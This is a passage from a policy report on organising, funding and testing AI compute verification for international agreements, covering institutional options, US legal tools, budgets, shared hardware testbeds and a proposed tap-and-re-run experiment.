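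The laboratory's managers and the Energy Department would decide what work to do. The engineers would work for the contractor that runs the laboratory, which at Sandia is a subsidiary of Honeywell. They could draw on decades of experience with nuclear verification, and Hastings-Woodhouse thinks they would need lighter security clearances than people building the most powerful models. She also suggests a defence contract with NVIDIA, which the government could compel the company to prioritise under the Defense Production Act. Compulsion might get NVIDIA's engineers onto the project, but it would be a poor way to win their enthusiasm.

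The project could start only if the Energy Department found money in its budget or Congress provided it. After that, it could last as long as its sponsor wanted. This suits a technology that will need repairs and new defences for many years, but it also makes an unsuccessful project harder to close.

Milton would model the UK AISI team on the institute's existing teams for red-teaming and for alignment research, which tries to make AI systems behave as people intend. AISI's leaders, and ultimately ministers, would make the decisions, and AISI would employ the core engineers. The team would do its own research, fund other British groups, and act as the UK's contact point for international talks. It could start almost immediately, without funding any outside group, by reviewing existing pilots, including Amodo's, and trying to disguise training as inference. Grants could follow, possibly with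 ARIA, the British agency for high-risk research, and then joint experiments with companies and other governments.

Milton believes that £10 million would put the UK in the lead, because he estimates that the world has spent less than £15 million on technical verification for international co-ordination, and perhaps as little as £5 million. AISI has good access to models, and he says it was the only government body outside the United States to receive Anthropic's Mythos model for safety testing. It can also ask the National Cyber Security Centre for help with attacks, and use national research computers such as Isambard for experiments. But Milton admits that the UK has no large AI data centres of its own, and it also has no major maker of AI chips, so American companies would have to co-operate before AISI could test anything at full scale. The proposal has no end date, so the team would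 last as long as ministers supported it.

At DARPA, a programme manager chooses several outside teams, which employ the engineers, sets milestones and can stop funding teams that fall behind. DARPA usually needs months to invite proposals and sign contracts for a new programme, which then runs for a few years before another agency or industry takes over the results. A DARPA programme would have better access to military and intelligence expertise than AIVEC. The Institute for Progress wants the DARPA programme to build complete prototypes and the National Science Foundation to fund the underlying science. The Foundation's funding would not need new money from Congress, because it has already set aside $1.5 billion over ten years for its X-Labs scheme, which supports organisations working on problems that universities and companies cannot easily solve.

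The Institute's precedent is Project Vela, which DARPA, then called ARPA, began in 1959 to detect nuclear tests. One part studied how to tell underground explosions from earthquakes and paid for roughly 120 standardised seismograph stations in about 60 countries. A second developed ground-based ways to detect tests high in the atmosphere. A third built satellites to detect explosions in space, with sensors from the Los Alamos and Sandia laboratories. The United States launched the first two satellites on 17 October 1963, a week after the Partial Test Ban Treaty came into force.

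Vela is a good argument for starting early, because the research began four years before there was a treaty to verify. But its success does not show that DARPA could develop equipment that a rival would agree to install. Vela's seismographs and satellites worked from a distance, without Soviet permission, whereas most AI verification tools have to sit inside the other side's data centres. The 1963 treaty left underground tests legal, partly because the two sides could not agree on inspections inside each other's territory.

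### The US legal tools

If two AI companies and a chip designer wanted to develop a network tap with NIST's help, they would probably sign a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA), a contract that Congress authorised in 1986 for federal laboratories and outside partners. The partners may contribute staff, equipment, facilities and money, and the laboratory may contribute all of these except money. The partners can normally own what their employees invent, while the government keeps a licence to use it. The laboratory must protect the partners' trade secrets and may keep commercially sensitive results confidential for up to five years.

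A CRADA would therefore suit joint experiments but could not cover all of AIVEC's work, which includes making grants. CAISI would need a separate legal power and budget for grants. Alternatively, a non-profit partner could hold the donors' money and pay the technical teams.

The two AI companies are competitors, so they also have to consider antitrust law. Under the National Cooperative Research Act of 1984, a court must weigh a joint research project's benefits against any harm to competition, and cannot treat the project as automatically illegal. If the partners notify the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission within 90 days of signing their agreement, anyone who successfully sues them over the notified work can recover only actual damages, instead of the usual three times that amount. Congress extended the Act to joint manufacturing in 1993, but the limit on damages covers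 manufacturing only if the main factories are in the United States and the owners come from countries that treat American companies fairly.

The Act would cover developing and testing the tap, but not an agreement to delay new models, because that restricts what the companies offer their customers. It also excludes exchanges of information about prices, costs and sales that the research does not reasonably require. These exclusions are a problem for AIVEC, which is supposed to give AI companies a forum for discussing verification. A discussion of how to verify a limit on training can easily turn into one about what the limit should be, and a CAISI official's presence does not make that legal.

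The Institute for Progress recommends new antitrust protection for a different purpose, which is to let companies share information about threats, especially attempts by Chinese companies to train models on the outputs of American ones. It warns that even for this purpose, a pending bill would give companies only a defence in court, probably after substantial litigation. AIVEC's members would need legal advice on a narrow written agenda for their meetings, and a pacing agreement between companies might need legislation.

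Advising the government could bring AIVEC under the Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972. In general, the Act applies when an agency sets up or controls a group that includes outsiders to get collective advice. The agency must file a charter, balance the group's membership, keep records and normally hold meetings in public with advance notice. It can close a meeting to protect classified information or trade secrets, but must give its reasons.

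The Act probably wouldn't cover a group that only builds and tests a network tap, but it could well cover one that CAISI co-leads and that recommends policy and helps diplomats prepare for talks. One solution would be to separate the technical work from the policy work. Government and company engineers could work together under a CRADA, while an independent non-profit published its own policy recommendations.

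### SEMATECH

SEMATECH is the best-known US precedent for a research consortium of rival companies and government. Fourteen American chipmakers, including Intel, IBM and Texas Instruments, founded it in 1987 because they were losing sales to Japanese competitors. Its budget was about $200 million a year. The Defense Department paid half through DARPA, and each member contributed 1% of its semiconductor sales, with a minimum of $1 million and a maximum of $15 million. SEMATECH had about 400 technical staff, roughly 220 of them on loan from members for six to 30 months.

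SEMATECH took almost a year to find a leader. Robert Noyce, a widely respected co-founder of Intel, became chief executive in the middle of 1988. By then the members had a harder problem to solve, deciding what to share. They had intended to develop manufacturing methods together, but each company's methods were among its most valuable secrets. SEMATECH therefore put more of its effort into improving the equipment that all the members bought from outside suppliers.

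LSI Logic and Micron left SEMATECH in 1992, and Harris left soon afterwards, after complaints about the new direction and the cost of membership. Some smaller chipmakers had never joined. T. J. Rodgers, who ran one of them, Cypress Semiconductor, was a prominent critic of giving public money to a consortium of his larger competitors. SEMATECH excluded foreign-owned companies and rejected an application from Hitachi's American subsidiary.

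In 1993 SEMATECH reached its main technical goal of making chips with 0.35-micrometre features using American equipment. At about the same time, American companies regained their lead over Japanese ones in world chip sales. It is hard to know how much SEMATECH contributed, because American companies were also moving from memory chips to more profitable microprocessors, South Korean companies were taking memory sales from Japan, and a 1986 trade agreement had limited Japanese price-cutting.

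Irwin and Klenow (1996), in *High-tech R&D subsidies*, examined the narrower question of how SEMATECH affected its members' own research spending. Their total spending should have risen if SEMATECH committed them to valuable research they would otherwise have neglected, and fallen if it let them share work that each had been doing separately. Public money would be easier to justify in the first case, because companies don't need a subsidy to save money by sharing work.

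They compared research spending as a share of sales at member and non-member chipmakers, before and after SEMATECH began. The comparison allowed for lasting differences between companies and for changes that affected the whole industry in a given year. They estimated that SEMATECH led its members to cut research spending by about $300 million a year, or 9%. This was three times the annual subsidy, so the industry spent less on research than it would have without SEMATECH, even counting the government's contribution.

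The result is consistent with members no longer duplicating one another's work. But spending figures cannot show whether members also stopped some useful research, and the companies that chose to join may have differed from the others in ways the calculation missed. SEMATECH's later history supports Irwin and Klenow's doubts about the subsidy. In 1994 its board decided to stop taking federal money after 1996, and the consortium continued for years on its members' contributions.

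Their finding is less worrying for AIVEC, because AI companies probably do little verification research that they could cut. The trouble over secrets is more relevant. Members of AIVEC would find it easier to co-operate on equipment they would buy from others, such as network taps, power meters and tamper-evident enclosures, than on anything that exposed how they train models. AIVEC may also be harder to hold together, because SEMATECH's members expected better factories and higher profits, whereas an AI company may gain little from verification unless a customer or a government demands it.

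### The NIST AI Consortium

NIST's own consortium is a more recent precedent. It began as the AI Safety Institute Consortium, with about 200 members, and grew to more than 280. On 29 May 2026 NIST renamed it the NIST AI Consortium and shifted its emphasis towards measuring AI, encouraging innovation and promoting American technology. Existing members did not have to reapply but had to sign an amendment accepting the changes.

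To join, an organisation sends a letter describing the role it wants, its expertise, and any products or data it can contribute. NIST vets applicants, accepts suitable ones on a first-come, first-served basis and asks them to sign a CRADA. Members may also provide computing infrastructure or host meetings. Foreign organisations can apply, but individuals cannot. By October NIST was describing the consortium's aim as a measurement science for "super intelligence". Dinner (2026) reports in *'We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself'* that this wording follows an executive order from President Trump that renamed AI, so it need not signal a new research goal.

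The consortium's rules would be awkward for AIVEC. According to NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs*, everyone who takes part, even temporarily, must be named in their organisation's agreement, and a new team member cannot start until NIST signs an amendment. This would slow down a team that needed a specialist attacker for a week. Members may describe their involvement publicly only in wording that NIST has approved, and must send opinion articles to NIST for clearance. But members of a verification project must be able to say openly that a device failed.

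After more than two years, outsiders also had no good way to judge what the consortium had achieved. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* found that NIST had not published records of the consortium's meetings, goals or accomplishments. Members may have contributed to NIST's guidance without public credit, so the lack of records doesn't prove that the consortium did nothing. The new plans are more specific. For example, one task group is to write preliminary drafts of standards for testing AI systems, which private standards bodies would then develop.

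AIVEC could begin as another task group within this consortium. That would save time on contracts, and some companies it needs may already be members. But it would have to work under rules written for a large, open group, within a body whose stated purpose is to promote AI development. A separate CRADA with a few companies would give AIVEC more control over its members and publications. The agreement should also require publication of results, which the existing model doesn't guarantee.

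### Matching the form to the circumstances

A founder can change the legal form later. At the end of 2026, the most practical start would be a private non-profit under one manager, because it could hire people and buy equipment without waiting for the White House. It could invite UK AISI to attack its prototypes and later sign a CRADA with NIST. Its founding documents should specify who can replace the manager, how the board will handle conflicts of interest, and which results would lead it to close, expand or hand over its work.

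A full consortium would make more sense once several AI companies had promised hardware and the US government had shown that it wanted the results. If the government wanted verification but the companies did not, DARPA or a national laboratory would be a better choice, since neither needs rival companies to agree on a joint programme.

| Form | Circumstances that favour it |
|---|---|
| Consortium led by CAISI and industry | Several companies will lend hardware and staff, and the White House supports the project |
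| Philanthropic project under one manager | Donors are ready, government support is uncertain, and the best technical approach is still unclear |
| Focused research organisation | One design looks promising, a strong engineering team is available, and a manufacturer wants to take it over |
| US national laboratory | The work needs classified knowledge, nuclear verification experience or decades of maintenance |
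| Team inside UK AISI | British ministers want to act before Washington does, and existing prototypes need expert reviewers and attackers |
| DARPA programme | Several competing designs deserve funding, and the US government wants working prototypes for national security |

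## Raising the money

A private non-profit of the kind described above would have to pay engineers for several years and obtain very expensive machines. Funders have supported AI verification before, but with much smaller sums than this would take.

### What funders have paid for so far

The best-documented grants date from late 2024. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEGs)* (2024), three funders expected to give $4.1 million for research on devices that can check or enforce a range of rules on an AI chip. Ammann and Dalrymple's guarantee processor is one such device. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, planned to give $2.7 million, the Future of Life Institute $1 million and the entrepreneur Blake Borgeson $0.4 million. The largest single grant was $1.229 million for the company Amodo. Another company, Earendil,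 was due $1.342 million for two projects.

Four advisers estimated how much good each applicant would do with extra money, and the funders decided how much weight to give each adviser. This method favours projects that at least one adviser is excited about over projects that everyone finds acceptable, which suits a young field where experts disagree about what will work. Nearly three quarters of the money was for companies. All of Tallinn's share was for companies and all of the Future of Life Institute's was for universities and non-profits, so an organisation's legal form may affect which donors can support it. The Survival and Flourishing Fund warned that some of the grants might fall through.

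Longview Philanthropy, which advises donors, published its *Request for Proposals on Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms (HEMs)* in 2025. It expected to award between $2 million and $10 million for prototypes, tamper-resistant enclosures, red-teaming, workshops and possibly a new focused research organisation. The call closed in June 2025. As of December 2026, there was no public list of who received awards or how much Longview's donors gave.

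These two rounds offer a rough check on Milton's estimate that the world has spent less than £15 million (about $20 million) on verification research for international co-ordination, and perhaps only £5–10 million. If Longview kept to its expected range, the two rounds total £5–11 million. That leaves little room for anyone else's spending within the £5–10 million estimate, so £15 million is the safer figure to use.

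There is little public evidence of new grants for verification itself in 2026. Some public money has reached the field, since a government-funded team is attacking Lucid Computing's devices. A much larger pledge covers AI safety research in general. EconoTimes' *NVIDIA Commits $250 Million in Compute for U.K. AI Safety Research* reports that NVIDIA will provide computing over five years, but not grants.

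### A three-year budget

Suppose that a founder wants to build and test a first set of verification tools in three years. All the figures here are illustrative.

| Item | Cost over three years | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| 20 engineers at $300,000 a year | $18 million | 55% |
| Three rack-scale AI systems at $3 million | $9 million | 27% |
| Three prizes of $1 million | $3 million | 9% |
| Red-teaming | $3 million | 9% |
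| **Total** | **$33 million** | |

If companies lend the racks, the founder needs $24 million in cash. That is still about six times the 2024 round, and more than Milton thinks anyone has spent on the field so far.

The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Change | Effect on the $33 million |
|---|---|
| Build a $20 million cluster instead of buying three racks | +$11 million |
| Borrow all three racks | −$9 million |
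| Keep the engineers for a fourth year | +$6 million |
| Pay $400,000 for each engineer | +$6 million |
| Employ eight engineers in the first year and 20 afterwards | −$3.6 million |
| Double the red-teaming | +$3 million |
| Nobody wins a prize | −$3 million |

The budget depends most on the size of the cluster and the length of the project. A one-year delay costs as much as two racks, so a founder shouldn't save money on hardware if engineers would then have to queue for it. Hiring gradually is more realistic than starting with 20 people, since the whole field has about 15 full-time engineers.

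Borrowing the racks helps even more with the first year's bill. Eight engineers would cost $2.4 million and buying the racks $9 million, a total of $11.4 million before any red-teaming. If the racks were borrowed, a single donor could pay for the first year.

The budget leaves out managers, lawyers, insurance, premises and electricity. Even if somebody else owns the racks, three of them drawing 120 kilowatts each would use about $1 million of electricity over three years at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. Adding 15% for the omitted costs brings the total to about $38 million.

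### Philanthropic grants

Philanthropy is well suited to paying the first salaries, because donors can fund work that has no customer and that no government has asked for. It is also fairly quick. Longview Philanthropy, for example, asked applicants for a statement of at most 300 words and aimed to reply within a month. It aimed to decide within three months of receiving a full application, so an applicant who took a month to write one could have an answer after about five months.

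Longview's conditions would also be a reasonable checklist for other funders. It wanted designs that worked with leading NVIDIA chips and could be in use within one to five years. Applicants had to say what kind of attacker they were defending against and how their work would reach chipmakers or data centres. Longview strongly preferred open publication of code and hardware designs. It would fund companies without taking a stake in them.

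For a focused research organisation, it considered a seed grant of $2–10 million, in the hope of having working devices within two to three years. If each engineer cost $300,000 a year, the grant would pay for two to eleven engineers for three years, with nothing left for machines. If Ammann and Dalrymple's estimate of $30 million for similar work is right, the founders would probably have had to start raising more money almost immediately.

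Longview Philanthropy holds regular check-ins, considers whether it would make the same grant again and carries out a new investigation before renewing it. This protects donors from paying for a failing project, but engineers may leave if they don't know whether their jobs will last. A reserve of six months' pay for 20 engineers would cost $3 million.

Several donors could reduce this risk by pooling their money. Carnegie Corporation of New York describes a consortium that funds work on nuclear dangers. Founders Pledge, Longview and PAX sapiens started it, a Swedish foundation joined later, and after one round of grants the members planned another for spring 2026. Pooling also lets applicants write one proposal instead of one for each donor. It reduces the risk less if all the donors rely on the same adviser, because they may all lose interest at once.

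### Company dues and lent machines

Membership dues suit costs that all the companies share, such as a consortium's staff and testbed upkeep. If the six companies in the White House accord split the $24 million equally, each would pay about $1.3 million a year, which is close to SEMATECH's minimum contribution in 1987. Companies that buy thousands of AI chips could easily afford this. Getting their lawyers to agree on voting rights, patents and antitrust safeguards is harder and could take a year.

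Rival AI companies already have a common channel for research grants. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* describes a fund of more than $10 million run by the industry's own body. The fund's second group of projects was chosen from over 100 proposals and includes tests of how much AI helps with cyberattacks, but none of those listed is about checking a data centre. Still, the fund shows that an industry body can pay outsiders to study its members' products.

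Dues can stop when a member changes strategy, as SEMATECH found when three companies left. A membership agreement should therefore require a year's notice of withdrawal and spread payments so that one member's departure doesn't end the project.

Companies give computing much more readily than cash. On 8 October 2026, eleven companies pledged AI tools and computing worth $2.4 billion to a US government programme that applies AI to scientific research, according to MeriTalk's *Tech Giants Commit $2.4B in AI, Computing Resources to Genesis Mission*. NVIDIA promised $1 billion, AMD $500 million, OpenAI $200 million, and Anthropic and Google $150 million each. The three racks in the worked budget would be worth less than 1% of NVIDIA's pledge.

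The Vanguard USA's *Genesis Mission gets $2.4B in compute credits from 11 firms* notes that the White House did not say when the credits would arrive or how the companies had calculated their value, so the headline figure should be treated with some caution. Amazon's commitment is more specific. MeriTalk reports that the company will provide $50 million in cloud credits over three years to research projects that it selects.

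Credits are also unsuitable for much verification research, because a researcher who rents time on a distant machine cannot attach a power meter, cut a cable or open the case. Credits would be useful for comparing model outputs or measuring how often a job gives the same result twice. For tamper-testing, a company would have to lend a physical machine and accept that it might be damaged.

The loan agreement should settle who pays for damage, how much notice the lender must give before taking the racks back, and whether testers may publish flaws they find in the lender's product. A sudden recall would be expensive, because 20 engineers cost $500,000 a month whether or not they have anything to test. Buying one rack for $3 million and borrowing two would let some work continue after a recall.

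### Government budgets

CAISI could not pay for this project without a large increase in its budget. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) gives its current funding as $11.0 million and the administration's request for the 2027 fiscal year as $28.0 million. The project's $24 million cash budget averages $8 million a year, or 73% of CAISI's current funding. The Institute for Progress wants CAISI to receive at least $84 million a year, three times the administration's request.

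Congress did not guarantee CAISI even its current funding. Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations Tech Funding in Commerce, Justice and Science Bill* quotes the wording as "up to $10,000,000" for CAISI, out of at least $55 million for NIST's AI work. NIST's slightly higher figure may include money from elsewhere in its budget.

According to the House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026), the proposed increase would support 34 new posts for AI work. Most of the money would go on evaluating American and foreign AI systems, and about $5 million on research and published evaluations, including the promotion of AI that "protects free speech and American values". AI verification is not among the listed uses, so CAISI would need a new instruction from Congress or the White House as well as the money.

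Agency money is also slow to arrive. The US fiscal year 2026 began in October 2025, but Congress agreed on its budget only in January 2026. The White House then reviews each agency's spending plan. By June 2026, according to Gates and Szakal, NIST was already preparing its request for fiscal year 2028, which begins in October 2027. A founder who starts lobbying now should therefore not expect new money before then, and probably not for some months after. Congress decides again every year, so a project that depends on CAISI needs another source of money in case the budget is late or smaller.

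The Commerce Department can find far larger sums for hardware research. In July 2026, NIST (2026) announced letters of intent to give seven companies $874 million for research on chips, memory and related equipment. A $33 million verification project would be less than 4% of that. But those grants are meant to make American computers faster, and it is easier to persuade this administration to fund that than to fund a way to check limits on how the computers are used.

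### X-Labs and small-business grants

The National Science Foundation (NSF) offers a better match in size. Its X-Labs scheme supports independent, full-time teams with large awards paid in stages. R&D World's *NSF's $1.5 billion X-Labs initiative promises flexibility but leaves key questions unanswered* reports that a team first receives up to $1.5 million for nine months of planning. If NSF selects it to continue, the team receives $10–50 million a year for two to three years, after which NSF decides whether to keep funding it. The worked budget, at $11 million a year, would fit near the bottom of that range.

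The obstacle is that none of the five topics NSF had announced by December 2026 is about AI verification. They cover scientific instruments, quantum systems, AI for physical systems, biological sequences and the physical limits of computing. NSF asked for suggestions for more topics in September, so researchers in the field have had at least one chance to propose AI verification.

Even if the case succeeded, the money would take time to arrive. NSF invited the first proposals in May 2026 and intended to start the planning stage in December, which would put the first large payments around September 2027. If it announced a verification topic in March 2027 and kept to the same timetable, the first large payments for that topic would come around July 2028.

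NSF also wants teams to produce technology that private investors will then pay to expand. A team developing proof of model identity could plausibly promise this, unlike one developing checks on secret military training. NSF's wider budget is uncertain too. The administration has asked Congress to cut it by 55%, which NSF estimates would reduce the share of competitive proposals it funds from 18% to 7%, according to the House Science Committee. The Institute for Progress would rather NSF saved its limited funds for other work if private donors fill the gap.

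Small Business Innovation Research grants suit a start-up with one component to test, such as a tamper-evident seal. A first award usually pays a few hundred thousand dollars for a feasibility study, and a second pays roughly $1–2 million for a prototype over about two years. The wait between the two awards can be long enough to bankrupt a small company. The scheme is for American-owned businesses, so Amodo could not apply directly. The scheme's legal authority lapsed in October 2025, so a founder would need to find an open call before counting on it. The Institute for Progress considers these grants useful only once a technology has some commercial potential.

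### Grants, milestones, prizes and purchase promises

A funder also has to decide when to pay. With an ordinary grant, the funder pays in advance, which suits research where nobody can yet describe the finished product. The funder bears most of the risk, and a team that makes little progress still gets its money until the grant ends.

Milestone payments split that risk between the funder and the team. For a network tap, the funder might pay one instalment when the tap records all traffic on a single rack, another when it does so at a working site for 30 days, and a third when outside attackers fail to get around it. This only works if the tests are good, because a poor test encourages the team to build something that passes it and does nothing more. Small teams also need some cash in advance to reach the first milestone.

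Prize contestants take nearly all the risk, which limits what they will spend. A team with a one-in-five chance of winning $1 million has an expected gain of $200,000, which would pay one engineer for eight months and leave nothing for hardware. Prizes therefore suit self-contained problems that people can work on with equipment they already have. They are a poor way to pay for maintenance, since the winner has no reason to fix the entry after collecting the money.

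A purchase commitment is a promise to buy a product that doesn't exist yet, provided it passes an agreed test. The Institute for Progress recommends such commitments for antiviral drugs and cites a $2.5 billion Energy Department programme that acts as a guaranteed customer for new power lines, but it does not propose one for verification. As an illustration, a funder could promise to buy 1,000 tamper-evident enclosures at $5,000 each, or $5 million in total, so that a manufacturer would know a production line had at least one customer.

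Committing to buy enclosures is riskier than committing to pay for a new power line, because somebody will eventually want the electricity. If governments never sign an agreement, the buyer will be left with enclosures it doesn't need. A new attack could also make them obsolete before delivery. Purchase commitments make sense only after a device has survived serious red-teaming and a government or company plans to install it. For the first three years, grants with a few milestones would be the best way to pay for the engineers, with small prizes for problems that outsiders can solve.

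### What customers might pay for

Commercial sales of verification tools could eventually replace some of the grants. A business that pays for a powerful model usually cannot see which model answers its requests, so the supplier could save money by substituting a smaller one. Verification tools would let the business confirm that it is getting the model it paid for.

Lucid Computing is already working on this kind of product. According to MATS's *Lucid Computing*, which describes the company's projects for trainee researchers, the company builds computing clusters that produce evidence of where data stayed, which model ran and whether the job ran correctly. Longview Philanthropy identifies two related needs: locating chips to enforce export controls and protecting model weights from theft. It says that AI companies are already hiring for hardware security. A verification company could therefore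 sell overlapping technology to several kinds of customer.

Milton goes further and suggests that every AI data centre in the world might eventually use verification tools, which could make their suppliers very valuable. This is possible, but it probably depends on a law or treaty that requires the tools.

The 20 engineers in the worked budget cost $6 million a year. A company could cover that with 300 customers paying $20,000 a year each, or by charging a 0.1% fee on $6 billion worth of inference a year. A mature product might reach either level, but a new company is unlikely to do so within three years.

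The larger problem is that commercial customers face weaker opponents than governments do. A bank that suspects its supplier of cutting costs may be satisfied with a signature from NVIDIA's existing security features, but a Chinese verifier checking an American data centre would not be. If most buyers accept the cheaper product, a company has little reason to pay for tools that resist a state, and even less reason to look for hidden training, which no ordinary customer has asked about.

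Sales could still help pay for the parts that both uses need, such as reproducible inference, network taps and trusted machines for re-running jobs. Funders would have to keep paying for the rest. If customers eventually paid for half of the engineers, the other half and the red-teaming would still cost funders $4 million a year.

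## Building shared testbeds and a pilot data centre

Engineers who design verification devices need real AI hardware to attach them to, and few can afford it. The Institute for Progress calls access to advanced hardware a major bottleneck and says one state-of-the-art server can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, a rack-scale system more than $3 million, and an ideal prototyping cluster perhaps tens of millions. A $2 million seed grant, the smallest that Longview Philanthropy planned for a new research organisation, would not cover a rack-scale system.

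Sharing hardware reduces the cost for each team. Six teams that each needed a rack for eight weeks a year would spend $18 million on separate racks, or $3 million if they took turns using one. The Institute wants AIVEC to organise this sharing by obtaining hardware from AI companies and large cloud firms, agreeing specifications with its members and giving research teams direct access.

### Which chips and network equipment

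The projects now under way use older NVIDIA chips. Amodo has a rack of H200s, and Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes a plan to fit devices to two servers with eight H100s each. The H200 is a reasonable choice because the US government has approved its sale to China, so both sides of an agreement could own it. But the most powerful models need larger systems. According to *AViD Workshop 2026*, the weights of these models take up several terabytes, while Lucid's 16 chips can hold only about 1.3 terabytes, at the usual 80 gigabytes per H100.

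A founder could start with a few older servers for destructive tests and one current rack for tests of speed and scale. The next addition should be a Chinese-made chip, because a verification device that works only with NVIDIA's products might miss part of China's computing.

Engineers can build network taps with smartNICs or FPGAs, which participants compared at the Future of Life Institute's 2026 workshop in Berkeley. A smartNIC, a network card with its own processor, is easier to experiment with. An FPGA, a chip whose circuits engineers can rewire for one task, offers better security. A testbed should have both, so that a team can try an idea quickly on a smartNIC and then rebuild it on an FPGA. Cankaya, in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, expects some sites to also need new transceivers, the parts that convert electrical signals into light, but notes that the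 industry is already moving towards the right type of optical fibre.

### Bought or lent, one site or several

The simplest approach is for the testbed to buy the machines that teams will damage and borrow the ones they will only measure. Owners are more likely to lend a $3 million rack if nobody plans to drill into it, and the testbed needs no one's permission to damage older servers that it owns.

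Britain already has a publicly funded testbed for AI hardware, though not for verification. ARIA's *Scaling Compute* describes the Scaling Inference Lab, which has £50 million from ARIA and £20 million from the UK's business department. The total is more than four times Milton's highest estimate of what the world has spent on verification for international co-ordination. The Lab builds working racks in which start-ups can try out new components, with the aim of making large AI systems cheaper. Each rack includes only one unproven technology. A verification testbed should follow the same rule in its early tests, because engineers who install three new devices at once may not be able to tell which one caused a failure. The Lab might accept a network tap as the unproven technology in one of its racks, though ARIA has announced no plan to do this.

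One site is cheaper to run and lets a small group of experts help every team. A second becomes useful once a device works. Engineers there can check that honest jobs still reproduce on machines they set up themselves, and they can try to cheat by splitting a training run between the two sites, which nobody can test inside one building. A single extra rack would be enough for both purposes. A second site in another country might also be open to some foreign researchers who can't visit the first.

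### Rules for access

A manager has to stop one team from destroying a machine that another team has booked, even on a testbed meant for breaking things. The rules below are illustrative.

| Equipment | Who may use it | What they may do |
|---|---|---|
| Older servers, bought | Any approved team | Open, rewire or destroy them |
| Current rack, lent | Teams whose device has already worked on an older server | Attach devices to cables and power supplies, and open the case with the lender's consent |
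| Sealed cluster for re-running jobs | Operators from two separate organisations, working together | Load the sampled jobs and wipe the machine afterwards |
| All of the above, during attack weeks | An independent red team | Anything in the test plan, including physical damage up to an agreed cost |

Teams cannot share these machines by the hour, as scientists share a supercomputer, because each team may change the wiring, and someone must then restore and check the rack. Bookings of several weeks make more sense. If restoring and checking a rack takes two days of each booking, the testbed loses 14% of its time with two-week bookings and 29% with one-week bookings. The manager should also keep some weeks free for urgent tests, such as tests of a newly discovered attack on a device that several teams use.

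Teams should normally own the devices they invent, but no builder should control the results of an attack on its own device. Lucid handles this well. The research institute that hosts its testbed sets the test plan without showing it to Lucid in advance, and the two agree on publication rules before testing begins.

A flaw in a lent chip is harder to handle, because chips of the same model may be running in thousands of data centres. Security researchers often give a manufacturer about 90 days to repair a product before they publish details of the flaw. Hardware flaws can take longer to fix, since some require a new version of the chip. The loan agreement could allow one extension, but it should set a final date after which the testbed publishes even if the lender objects. If an intelligence agency breaks into a device and refuses to explain how, the testbed should at least announce that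 the device failed.

### A first experiment

A good first claim to test would be that one rack ran only inference, on one named model, for a week. The model should be publicly downloadable, so that a leak would do no harm. One team would act as the prover and another as the verifier.

1. The teams agree on what the prover must declare and on how close two results must be to count as a match.
2. They fit a tap to every cable that carries data into or out of the rack, and search for cables they have missed. The prover puts its own passive splitters on the taps' output cables, so that it can see everything the taps send.
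3. The prover runs its jobs and records the model, inputs, random numbers and outputs of each. Meanwhile the taps take fingerprints of the traffic and give the verifier only those.
4. The prover commits to its finished record by handing over a fingerprint of it. The verifier then picks about 300 jobs at random, as in the earlier spot-check example.
5. The prover sends the underlying data for those jobs to a sealed cluster with no outside connection. The cluster checks the data against the taps' fingerprints, re-runs the jobs and compares the results.
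6. The cluster releases the number of mismatches and nothing else. The teams then wipe it.
7. The teams repeat the week while a red team tries to hide some training or to smuggle out a planted secret file.

The week in which the prover is honest matters as much as the week in which it cheats, because it shows how often the system would wrongly flag an honest prover. At the AVID workshop, Roy Rinberg of Harvard University presented a prototype designed to overcome the variation between honest runs. A testbed would be a good place for others to check how well it works.

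The taps in this experiment follow the design of Cankaya and colleagues, in which an auditor can later demand the data behind any fingerprint. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* explains why the taps only collect evidence and another machine evaluates it. Re-running a job needs fast, complicated chips that neither side can fully inspect. Taking fingerprints, comparing results and controlling what leaves the cluster need only very simple devices, so the design runs the security-critical work on these. If cryptographic proofs become fast enough, they could replace the sealed cluster.

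A prover might also send data out without using the cables, for example with a hidden radio transmitter. In *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses*, MIRI, a US non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, proposes countering this with enclosures, sensors, jamming and unannounced inspections. It estimates that the parts would cost less than 1% of the price of the monitored cluster, or under $30,000 for a $3 million rack, excluding inspectors' pay. Because this is only a design, a testbed should let attackers try to get a signal out before anyone relies on it.

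### Measuring the cost

An AI company will want to know how much the devices slow its work. The basic test is to run the same job on the same machines with the devices off and then on. If the job takes 100 hours with them off and 104 hours with them on, the overhead is 4%. On a $100 million training run, that adds $4 million of computing time, assuming cost rises in proportion to hours.

Engineers should repeat the test, because identical jobs do not always take the same time. If run times typically vary by about two hours in either direction, a four-hour difference between one run with the devices and one without could easily be chance. With five runs of each kind, the uncertainty in the average difference falls to about 1.3 hours, and a four-hour slowdown would be fairly convincing.

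They should also state whether they measured running time, output or delay. If jobs take 4% longer, the data centre completes 3.8% fewer of them, but if jobs take twice as long, the overhead is 100% and output falls by half. By either measure, a 4% slowdown would miss the illustrative target of losing at most 2% of inference output. Users of inference also notice delay, and a tap could make every answer arrive half a second later without changing total output.

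Besides running time, a full account of the cost would include the price of the devices, their electricity, the staff who maintain them, and the cluster that re-runs jobs. For example, if the devices cost $1 million and last for five training runs, they add $200,000 to each. Results from one rack may also be a poor guide to a large site. In a big training run, thousands of chips repeatedly wait for the slowest, so a small delay on one cable can hold up all of them. But fixed costs, such as setting up the sealed cluster, become a smaller share of the total as the site grows.

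### What exists so far

Amodo's pilot is the closest to the experiment described above, because it combines network taps with re-running inference jobs. The company is building it in Sheffield, where it also has a research cluster that Milton says is open to collaborators. Other Amodo engineers are working on power analysis and on wiping memory in a way that a verifier can confirm. An initial wiping test took about 24 hours for one rack and still appears to have left more than 100 terabytes unwiped.

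A reliable wipe would also be valuable outside the sealed cluster. At the AVID workshop, Mauricio Baker of RAND outlined a system that would use challenges to a machine's memory, or proofs that the memory is empty, to show what a data centre is doing. It would not need new devices inside the data centre, which would save money and avoid some security problems. Amodo's result suggests that at least the proofs of empty memory need a lot more work.

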